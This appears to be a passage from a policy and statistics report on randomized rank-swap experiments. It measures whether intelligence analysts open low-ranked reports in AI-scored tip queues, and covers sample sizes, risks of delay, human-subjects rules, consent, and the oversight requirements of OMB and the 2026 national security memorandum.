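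The inventories have large gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, exempts the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* notes that the department left some information out of its 2024 list because it was sensitive to law enforcement. The 2025 list has 50 FBI uses of AI, but FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that none of the high-impact uses had completed the required risk-management steps.

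Allied agencies describe their systems in more general terms. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, planned to use AI to "highlight significant data for review by our analysts", according to its *Pioneering a New National Security*. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a think-tank study, listed filtering and triaging bulk-collected material among the possible uses of AI, and found none that could replace human judgement. New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security found in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) that both agencies used AI for tasks such as triaging large amounts of data "for further human analysis", and that neither relied on its outputs for decisions.

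If software highlights 200 items and the analyst reads 20, a human has made every decision that anyone made, even though nobody looked at the other 180 items. Swap experiments are best suited to queues of this kind.

### Search terms and their counterparts

| In search | In an analyst's queue | What the software has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Display | One ordered list on one analyst's screen | The order shown, and each later change to it |
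| Click | Opening a report | Who opened it, when, and its rank at that moment |
| Time on page | Time working on the report | Active minutes, leaving out time when the workstation is idle |
| Purchase | Escalation | Referral, written report, new case or request for action |

Escalation means different things in different offices. At the ICE tip line, research specialists query databases, analyse the results, write investigative reports and refer leads to the responsible office, according to a notice in the Federal Register. An agency would have to choose which of these steps counts as escalation before it looks at any of the experiment's results.

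Openings and escalations can give different curves. Suppose analysts open 30% of the reports that a swap leaves at rank 1 and escalate 6% of all reports at that rank. For comparable reports at rank 10, they open 12% and escalate 1.8%. The ratio of the rank 10 rate to the rank 1 rate is 0.40 for openings and 0.30 for escalations. The escalation ratio is lower because analysts escalate 20% of the reports they open at rank 1 but only 15% of those they open at rank 10. They may be tired by the time they reach rank 10, or may take a low-ranked report less seriously.

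Both ratios are fair randomized comparisons because they count every display. The share of opened reports that analysts escalate falls here from 20% to 15%, but this is not a fair randomized comparison because rank affects which reports get opened. The reports opened at rank 10 may differ from those opened at rank 1.

### When analysts have to clear every item

In a queue like the one Maguire describes, a curve of opening rates would be flat and useless. Rank can still change how long an item waits, how much time an analyst spends on it and how thoroughly they check it.

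Measuring delay doesn't require an experiment, because ordinary timestamps show how long each tip waits. If an examiner spends ten minutes on each tip, the tip at rank 31 waits five hours. Delay can also change quickly with intake. In September 2024 the FBI's deputy director said the bureau typically received about 4,000 calls and emails a day but had recently received more than 7,000 in one day, a record, according to The Washington Times (2024). If a typical day's intake takes the staff a full day to process, the same staff would need nearly two days to process that one.

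Time and thoroughness are harder to interpret, because low-scoring tips may deserve less work. Random order removes this difference between early and late tips. The agency could take two tips with nearly equal scores, randomly place one early in the shift and the other late, and compare the minutes spent, database searches, requests for second review and escalations. In the breast screening trial, experts examined every case but recalled fewer women as the session went on, so a tip's place in the shift could plausibly affect analysts' decisions even when they skip nothing.

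Time spent is also cheaper to measure than openings, because every item supplies a figure. Suppose the logarithm of minutes per tip has a standard deviation of 0.8, which would mean that tips vary a lot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, the agency would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² ÷ (log 1.1)² ≈ 1,100

tips at each position. If 40 examiners each have one such pair a day, this takes about 28 working days, though somewhat longer if examiners differ in how they slow down or speed up.

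Rare failures would take much longer to detect. A month of swaps would not reveal a drop in thoroughness that causes one extra missed threat in 10,000 tips. The agency would have to use the minutes analysts spend and the searches they run as warning signs, or plant test items.

### How a work queue differs from a page of results

Unlike search results, the items in many work queues move while a reader is looking at them, and one reader's choices affect what another sees.

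When analysts share a queue, one may claim a report before the others can open it. In the log, the others would then appear to have passed it over. The software should therefore record each claim and stop counting the report as available to others from that moment. Even so, a swap on one analyst's screen can change what the others see. If a swap moves a report to the top of analyst A's list and A claims it, the report disappears from analyst B's list, whatever order B was assigned.

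The cleanest solution is to divide incoming reports among analysts before ordering them, so that each has a separate queue. Otherwise the agency should give everyone on a team the same order for a shift and treat the team's shift as one unit. This yields much less data, because 40 analysts in four teams would see four independent orders a day instead of 40.

Ranks also shift during the day. New reports push old ones down, and the rest move up when finished ones drop off the list. A report that starts at rank 12 may be at the top by noon. To measure how starting rank affects the chance that an analyst opens a report by the end of the shift, the agency should analyse each report at its starting rank and ignore later movement. To measure where analysts look at a given moment, it should hold the order fixed for a short session and save new arrivals for the next list. The first method will usually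 give a flatter curve because reports rise as others leave.

Unopened reports may return to the queue the next day, which complicates the results. Analysts are less likely to open a report they have already seen and rejected, whereas a report they never reached is only older. Counting only a report's first appearance in each analyst's queue avoids mixing these two cases. It also limits the effect of ageing, since a warning about an event on Tuesday has little value on Wednesday at any rank.

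### What a year of adjacent swaps would show

Google's experiments used millions of searches, but an intelligence desk may produce only a few thousand displays a year. If 40 analysts each open one queue a day for 250 days, they produce 10,000 displays. If the software pairs the ranks as FairPairs does, each display tests half of the neighbouring pairs, which gives 5,000 tests of each pair.

Suppose also that the opening rate falls by about 16% with each rank, from 30% at rank 1 to 6% at rank 10. In the variance formula for a chain of swaps, a rank with opening rate p adds (1 − p) ÷ p, divided by the number of displays, to each link it belongs to. Ranks 1 and 10 each belong to one link, and the ranks between them belong to two.

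| Rank | Opening rate p | (1 − p) ÷ p | Links | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 2.99 | 2 | 5.97 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 3.77 | 2 | 7.53 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 4.70 | 2 | 9.40 |
| 5 | 14.7% | 5.82 | 2 | 11.63 |
| 6 | 12.3% | 7.15 | 2 | 14.30 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 8.75 | 2 | 17.49 |
| 8 | 8.6% | 10.65 | 2 | 21.31 |
| 9 | 7.2% | 12.94 | 2 | 25.87 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 15.67 | 1 | 15.67 |
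| Total | | | | 131.5 |

The remaining steps are short:

1. The variance of the log of the estimate is 131.5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0263.
2. The standard error is √0.0263 = 0.162.
3. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.162 = 0.318 on the log scale.
4. Since exp(0.318) = 1.37, the estimate for rank 10 is good to a factor of about 1.4 either way.

If the true rate at which analysts look at rank 10 is 0.40 times the rate for rank 1, a typical interval for that ratio would run from 0.29 to 0.55. That would show that attention falls, but not whether it falls by at least half.

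The calculation treats all displays as independent, although each analyst contributes 125 of them to every pair. If ρ is the correlation between displays from the same analyst, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (125 − 1) × ρ

so a correlation of only 0.024 quadruples it. The margin then doubles to 0.636, and the estimate is good only to a factor of about 1.9. The interval in the example widens to between 0.21 and 0.76.

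Quadrupling may be too pessimistic, because an analyst who opens more reports than their colleagues at every rank raises both rates in a ratio, and most of the difference cancels. Differences in how far down the queue analysts read don't cancel. The agency can measure the resulting uncertainty by recalculating the curve many times, each time drawing 40 analysts at random from the original 40 with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the estimates vary.

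Adding analysts would help more than adding days. If the correlation stayed the same, 80 analysts participating for half a year would supply the same 10,000 displays, but each analyst would contribute only about 62 displays to a pair, and the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7.

Escalations are too rare to give a useful curve at this scale. If analysts escalate one-fifth as many reports as they open at each rank, the factor for rank 10 is about 2.1 even if the displays are independent. An agency this size should use opens as its main outcome and report escalations as supporting evidence.

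### Choosing between the four designs

Harvesting from a trial of two scoring models disturbs analysts least, since each sees a list that a serious model produced. How much it reveals depends on how often the models rank reports differently, which varied widely between the two live tests by Agarwal and colleagues. If an agency's models differed as little as Google Drive's two rankers did, its 10,000 displays would contain about 220 reports that one model ranked first and the other second, and about three that one ranked first and the other fifth. If they differed as much as the three arXiv rankers did, the figures would be about 5,100 and 2,000. The agency can measure the difference beforehand by running both models on last month's reports and counting the reports they rank differently.

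The agency should run the models side by side and choose one at random for each queue. Comparing logs from successive models is less reliable, because a change in the reports or the staff can look like a change in attention. This is especially likely in a crisis, when an agency that has just missed something may adjust its scoring in response, so that the ranking and the incoming reports change at the same time. With random assignment, the agency can estimate the curve of attention by rank separately for the periods before and during the crisis.

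If no trial is planned, the agency has to move reports deliberately. Wang and colleagues thought adjacent swaps might have to run longer than landmark swaps, but left comparing the traffic each needs to later work. For a rough comparison using the 40-analyst desk, suppose that analysts always look at rank 1, and that opening rates fall from 30% to 6% because relative examination falls steadily from 1 to 0.40 and relevance falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.15. The table shows what each design would need to estimate relative examination at rank 10 to within a factor of 1.4, treating displays as independent.

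| Design | Displays needed | Extra times analysts miss the model's top report | Openings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swaps, nine links | 10,000 | 240 | 26 |
| Landmark swap of ranks 1 and 10 | 520 | 155 | 23 |
| Full shuffle of the top ten | 540 | 180 | 49 |
| Three links: 1–2, 2–5, 5–10 | 2,550 | 60 | 22 |

Adjacent swaps cause few misses per display, but they need so many displays that analysts miss the top report more often in total than they would during a short full shuffle. However, an adjacent swap at worst moves the top report to rank 2, where analysts miss it 10% of the time in this example, while a shuffle or landmark swap can move it to rank 10, where they miss it 60% of the time.

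The chain with three longer links does better than nine adjacent links on every measure in the table. It still moves the top report by only one rank, and it multiplies three ratios instead of nine. The software would test two pairs, ranks 1 and 2 and ranks 5 and 10, on half of the displays, and ranks 2 and 5 on the other half. Over the full 10,000 displays, the factor would narrow to about 1.2, or 1.4 if the variance quadruples. The chain doesn't measure ranks 3, 4 and 6 to 9, so it could miss a sudden drop at the bottom of the screen. Records of what reached the screen can show whether there is one.

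The agency could also estimate attention at rank 30 with the same displays by adding a link between ranks 10 and 30 to the links that test ranks 2 and 5. If analysts open 2% of reports at rank 30, that estimate would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, or 1.7 with the larger variance.

Another way to limit harm is to swap only reports with nearly equal scores. If the model gives one report 0.81 and another 0.80, its order is only slightly more likely to be right than a random one, and reversing it does almost no harm on average. The rule has to depend only on the scores, and the analysis has to leave out ineligible pairs whether or not they would have been swapped. If 60% of neighbouring pairs qualify, the nine-link estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.4. It will be less precise if the top scores are usually far apart, since there would then be hardly any data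 for the link between ranks 1 and 2. Few reports at ranks 5 and 10 will have nearly equal scores, so the rule is less useful for the longer links.

For most agencies, the best choice is therefore a randomized model trial if one is already due. Otherwise, it is adjacent swaps among reports with near-equal scores at the top of the queue, combined with a few longer-range swaps further down. Landmark swaps of the top report and full shuffles are better suited to mock queues of old reports, where a missed report does no damage. Volunteers may read a mock queue more carefully than a real one, but the agency can check this by running the adjacent-swap design in both.

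### A protocol

For a live queue with a separate list for each analyst, the experiment could run as follows.

1. Before changing anything, the agency logs ordinary work for a month. This gives the opening rates for the sample-size calculation and shows how often analysts re-sort or filter the list. Someone who always sorts by date never sees the model's order and should not be in the experiment.
2. Managers list the reports that must never move, such as those flagged as a threat to life. These stay at the top, and the ranks in the experiment start below them.
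3. The statisticians write down the main outcome, the ranks to compare, the largest score gap that allows an adjacent swap, the length of the trial and the method of calculating intervals. They also name the few comparisons between desks or types of report that they intend to make.
4. The server, not the analyst's browser, draws the pairs and the swaps before it displays the list. It uses probability one half for every eligible pair and records the draws that leave a pair alone as well as those that exchange it.
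5. The order stays the same when the analyst refreshes the screen. A report that jumps between ranks would attract attention for the wrong reason.
6. For each display, the software stores the model's version, every score, the model's order, the order shown and the length of the queue. It then adds what reached the screen, and every claim, opening, escalation and closure with its time. A code replaces the analyst's name.
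7. For the first two weeks, the software draws and records swaps but displays the model's order. Reports drawn for a swap should get opened as often as the rest. If they don't, something is wrong with the assignment or the log.
8. The live swaps then run for the planned period. The statisticians don't stop early because the curve looks interesting, since repeated looks make chance findings more likely. A separate person watches for harm and can halt the trial at any time.

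The written plan should also state the decision that depends on the result. Suppose managers would shorten the queue only if relative examination at rank 10 were clearly below 0.5. If the true value is 0.40, a year of nine-link swaps would probably give an interval that includes 0.5, even with independent displays. The three longer links would give an interval of about 0.34 to 0.47. But with strong correlation within analysts, that interval would also include 0.5, and the agency would need more analysts before the trial was worth starting.

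Several checks can run while data comes in. With 5,000 displays of a pair, the number of exchanges should fall between about 2,430 and 2,570 95% of the time. A larger imbalance points to the kind of fault that spoiled Wikimedia's test. Exchanged and unexchanged pairs should also have similar scores, ages and subjects. Once a week, someone should compare a few analysts' screens with the orders in the log.

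After the trial, the statisticians compare direct and chained estimates where both exist, calculate the ratios separately for strong and weak reports, and compare the early months with the late ones. If the curve flattens during the trial, analysts may have noticed the swaps and started reading further down the queue. The estimates must also stay within the upper limits from the screen records.

Some organizations already have a review process that such a plan could fit into. An FBI official told FedScoop in 2026 that an AI review board tests each of the bureau's uses of AI in a variety of environments. In New Zealand, Horsley sees a chance to build in procedures for independent oversight while the agencies are still early in adopting AI. Recording the order that each analyst saw is much easier if an agency includes a log when it first builds a queue than if it has to reconstruct the order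 afterwards. Even if the agency never ran a swap, the log would let an inspector check how much of a ranked list people had opened.

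## Delay, consent and the rules on experiments with staff

Search companies could accept the small losses they measured from swaps because a badly placed email rarely hurts anyone. In an intelligence queue, moving an urgent report down could lead to deaths. The average delay from a swap is tiny, but it is a poor measure of this risk.

### How long a swap makes a report wait

Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes on each report and works straight down the queue. If the software swaps the reports at ranks 5 and 6, the first waits ten minutes longer and the second ten minutes less, so the average wait stays the same. With FairPairs, a report in the middle of the queue moves down on a quarter of displays and up on another quarter, so its expected wait doesn't change. The report at rank 1 can only move down, which it does on a quarter of displays, so it waits 2.5 minutes longer on average.

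Some swaps cause much longer delays. A demoted report waits for as long as the report that overtook it takes, so if one report in 20 needs three hours of follow-up, one swap in 20 causes a three-hour delay. The delay is even longer at the end of the shift, where a report that moves from rank 48 to rank 49 waits an extra 970 minutes, until the next day's shift starts. If the software swapped each of the first 48 neighbouring pairs once, on different days, the demoted reports would wait an extra 1,440 minutes in total, 970 of them because of the last pair.

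The average also gives every report equal weight, although a delay makes no difference to most of them. Suppose the software tests the long link between ranks 10 and 30 on 5,000 displays and swaps the two reports on half of them. As in the example with planted reports, analysts open 60% of important reports at rank 10 and 20% at rank 30. One in 1,000 of the reports that the model ranks tenth is important, and one in 2,000 of those it ranks thirtieth.

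| Model's rank | Important reports | Missed without the trial | Missed with the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

For every 10,000 reports at these two ranks, the swaps cause analysts to miss an average of one important report and find 0.5 that they would otherwise have missed, so the trial adds a net 0.5 missed reports. After an attack, an inquiry would notice a report missed because of a swap but would probably never hear of one found because of a swap.

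The risk of delay deserves the most thought for reports far down the list. Managers will exempt reports that the model scores as urgent, so the urgent reports still exposed to swaps are those it scored too low. If a swap moves one of these further down, it may never be opened.

The best reply to the objection is that analysts already miss four important reports under the usual order, and nobody knows this without some measurement. If the results led managers to shorten the queue or add staff, and analysts then opened half of the important reports at rank 30, they would miss 0.75 fewer over the next 5,000 displays. That reduction is larger than the number of extra reports missed because of the trial. But the benefit depends on managers acting on the results, and the people who benefit later are not the people the trial put at risk.

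### What each safeguard costs

Keeping the highest-scoring reports in place protects them from delay, but it prevents the experiment from comparing attention at their ranks with attention at lower ranks. If the top five reports never move, the experiment estimates θ_k ÷ θ_6 instead of θ_k ÷ θ_1. That ratio still sets an upper limit on θ_k, but the agency doesn't learn how attention changes over ranks 1 to 5, where a missed report could do the most damage. Timestamps and screen records can provide only part of that information.

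Swapping only reports with nearly equal scores reduces the average harm, but those reports can still differ in urgency. The FBI's model, for example, could give two tips the same lead value when one describes a shooting planned for this afternoon and the other a fraud that ended last year. The software should also match reports by type and deadline. Fewer pairs will then qualify, so the trial will take longer.

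If each report takes ten minutes, a one-hour limit on the extra wait allows moves of up to six ranks. That is enough for the links between ranks 1 and 2, 2 and 5, and 5 and 10, but not for the link between 10 and 30, which adds 200 minutes. Because some reports take much longer than ten minutes, the software would also have to put a demoted report back once its hour was up. Openings after that point would no longer show the effect of the swap.

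The agency also needs a rule for stopping the trial. In the example, a rule that ended the trial after any missed important report would have a 99% chance of ending it, even though 3.5 of the 4.5 expected misses would have happened without the trial. Counting only reports that analysts missed after the software moved them down lowers the chance to 86%, if the agency learns of every miss. Because a halt is so likely, the agency should test the swap between ranks 10 and 30 in a mock queue of old reports instead.

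### Research or quality control

American rules on experiments with people apply to research, so an agency first has to decide whether its trial is research. The main regulation is the Common Rule, which federal departments adopt in their own codes. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Interventions include changing a person's environment for research purposes. Reordering an analyst's queue would fit that description, and the analysts would be human subjects.

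Whether the trial counts as research therefore depends more on its purpose than on its method. Managers who swap reports in one queue to decide how long that queue should be are checking their own work, but the same swaps are research if the managers run them to find out how analysts in general read ranked lists.

The Common Rule also excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, homeland security, defense or other national security missions, and each agency determines which activities qualify. The head of the agency makes the final judgement on whether the rule covers an activity, but that judgement must be consistent with the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on people.

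Section 2.10 of the Department of Defense's copy of *Executive Order 12333*, the presidential order that governs American intelligence work, also bars intelligence agencies from research on human subjects unless they follow the health department's guidelines and document consent as those guidelines require. The order covers the FBI's intelligence elements and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security, but its list of agencies does not name ICE. The order doesn't define research separately, so an evaluation that falls outside the Common Rule's definition would probably fall outside this clause too.

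The Defense Department has a more specific instruction, which the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints along with the Air Force's own rules. The instruction applies to the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, whether or not the work is classified. It excludes evaluations designed solely to assess Defense Department programs, if only the officials who run or oversee the program will use the results. A swap trial on one queue could qualify for this exclusion, but not if the agency also planned to publish the curve or share it as general guidance.

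Calling the trial operational would not get around this. The instruction limits operational activities to those carried out solely in support of the department's mission. The Air Force holds that research on people always aims at general knowledge and so can never be "solely" operational.

If a Defense Department trial does count as research, the requirements are demanding:

- Analysts must normally consent in advance when the main purpose of an intervention is to measure its effect, as it is with a swap. The department can waive this only for research that advances a medical product and meets other conditions. A secret trial is therefore impossible unless the research falls into an exempt category.
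- Supervisors may not influence their staff to take part, and may not attend recruitment or consent sessions.
- The consent form must mention any risk to an analyst's security clearance or fitness for duty.
- If analysts would see or supply classified information as part of the research, the department's central office for human research protections has to approve it.
- In the Air Force, research that involves AI tools also has to show how it meets the department's ethical principles for AI.

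Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Department of Defense (DoD) Requirements for the Conduct of Human Subjects Research* (2025) shows that in September 2025 the department was still applying the instruction to research it funds.

These rules protect the analysts, who risk little from a swap. The main danger is that a late warning would hurt members of the public, who are not subjects of the study and cannot consent to it. The rules also make it easier to keep results private than to share them, because sharing can make an evaluation count as research. An agency can correct for both problems. HHS notes that department heads may apply some or all of the Common Rule's requirements to activities the rule doesn't cover. An agency could have an independent board review the limits on delay even if its lawyers classed the trial as quality control. It should get that classification in writing before the first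 swap.

### Telling the analysts

Analysts who know about the trial may read further down the list than usual, which would make the curve too flat. If the trial is secret and analysts discover it, they may stop trusting the queue and its managers, and they may dismiss a real fault in the model as another experiment.

A general notice largely avoids both problems. The agency can tell analysts that the order of some reports will vary at random during the year, and explain the reason and the safeguards, without saying which ranks or days are involved. Defense Department rules appear to allow this even when the trial counts as research. For studies with minimal risk, a review board may alter some elements of consent, provided participants know the risks and that taking part is voluntary.

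The agency can measure the effect of the notice by announcing the trial to different teams on randomly chosen dates, before any swaps begin. If analysts scroll to rank 30 on 35% of displays in teams that haven't heard about the trial and on 45% in teams that have, the notice has made them scroll further. The agency should then either wait for the difference to shrink before starting the swaps or treat the curve of attention by rank as an overestimate of ordinary attention. Scrolling records won't show whether analysts also read each title more carefully.

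Letting people decline could bias the result, because those who opt out may be the ones who skim most. Suppose ten of 40 analysts opt out and look at rank 10 0.1 times as often as at rank 1, while the other 30 look there 0.5 times as often. If everyone looks at rank 1 equally often, the figure for the whole desk is 0.4, but the trial would give 0.5. The agency could move people who declined to a queue without swaps, but it could not assume that they read like the volunteers. Comparing how far both groups scrolled before the announcement would show whether they differed.

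The White House budget office (OMB) takes a similar approach to pilots of new AI tools. Its memorandum M-25-21 (2025) exempts small, short pilots from OMB's minimum risk practices if, among other conditions, people can opt in and out where possible and get enough notice to make an informed decision. The same standard would suit a swap trial on an established queue, even though such a trial is not a pilot of a new tool.

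### Keeping the results from becoming a staff rating

Analysts have good reason to ask whether a trial will affect their careers. A year of swaps gives only a very imprecise estimate of how one person's attention varies with position in the queue, so using it to rank staff would be unfair and unpopular. Differences between analysts may also reflect harder subjects or longer queues.

Reporting only group averages helps, but managers can sometimes use them to calculate one person's rate. Suppose a desk of 20 analysts opens 30% of reports at rank 5, and the average for the same period without one of those analysts is 31%. If every analyst was shown the same number of reports at that rank, the missing analyst's rate was 20 × 30 − 19 × 31, or 11%. The agency should therefore fix the groups in advance and never publish averages for overlapping groups. It should also keep the key that links codes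 to names away from supervisors, and delete it when the analysis is finished.

A promise with legal force would be stronger. According to the Department of the Air Force, Defense Department organisations can collect data for statistical purposes only under a statutory pledge of confidentiality, which bars them from disclosing it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the person's consent. A pledge that covered only the swaps wouldn't fully protect analysts, because the screen and opening logs could identify a slow reader without any experiment. The agency would have to decide whether the pledge could cover those logs too.

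At civilian agencies, software that graded analysts by how closely they followed a model's ranking could also require extra safeguards. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact, and so subject to those safeguards, when its output is a principal basis for decisions about pay, promotion or performance management.

### A measured blind spot

A curve that shows where analysts stop reading would help an adversary estimate how many false tips would make them unlikely to open a genuine warning. With the opening rates in the example above, 20 false tips that score higher than a genuine warning at rank 10 would push it down to rank 30 and cut the chance that analysts open it from 60% to 20%. The adversary would also need to know something about the scoring model, and could guess without the curve that low-ranked reports get less attention.

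The agency could publish its method and safeguards but restrict the curve, the length of the queue and the scoring rules. That would let outsiders criticise the design without learning where the gaps are. They could not check the result, so an independent person with the right clearance, such as an inspector general, should have the data as well as the summary.

If a trial showed that analysts miss 80% of important reports at rank 30, the agency would find any later failure harder to excuse. Managers may therefore prefer not to run the trial, or may restrict an embarrassing result in the name of security. The agency could make the results harder to suppress by sending the inspector general the analysis plan before the trial, with a date for delivering them.

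### Official requirements to monitor human oversight

Some agencies already have duties that a trial could help them meet. Under M-25-21, civilian agencies that use high-impact AI must monitor it for harmful effects and, where feasible, have people review it periodically. They must also train, assess and oversee the staff who interpret and act on its output. OMB counts AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, among other things, and presumes that AI used for social media monitoring by law enforcement qualifies. OMB also recognises that risks can arise when software "silently declines to take an action". A report that a model ranks too low for anyone to open is an example.

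The memorandum does not specify how agencies should assess their staff. A training certificate shows that analysts know how to use the queue, but not whether they look at the item at rank 30. A swap trial would help establish whether they do, and repeating it after a major change to the model would show whether their attention had shifted.

Intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices, though OMB encourages them to. Their own rules changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which had sections on effective human oversight and safeguards for federal personnel. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential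 Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps.

The new memorandum does require national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct the system as needed. It also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due in early September 2026. That policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent with the civilian rules as is appropriate. Neither the definition nor the order mentions attention by rank. But the outcomes of a machine-ordered queue include the reports that nobody opens, and an agency does not monitor those outcomes if it records only the decisions its analysts make.
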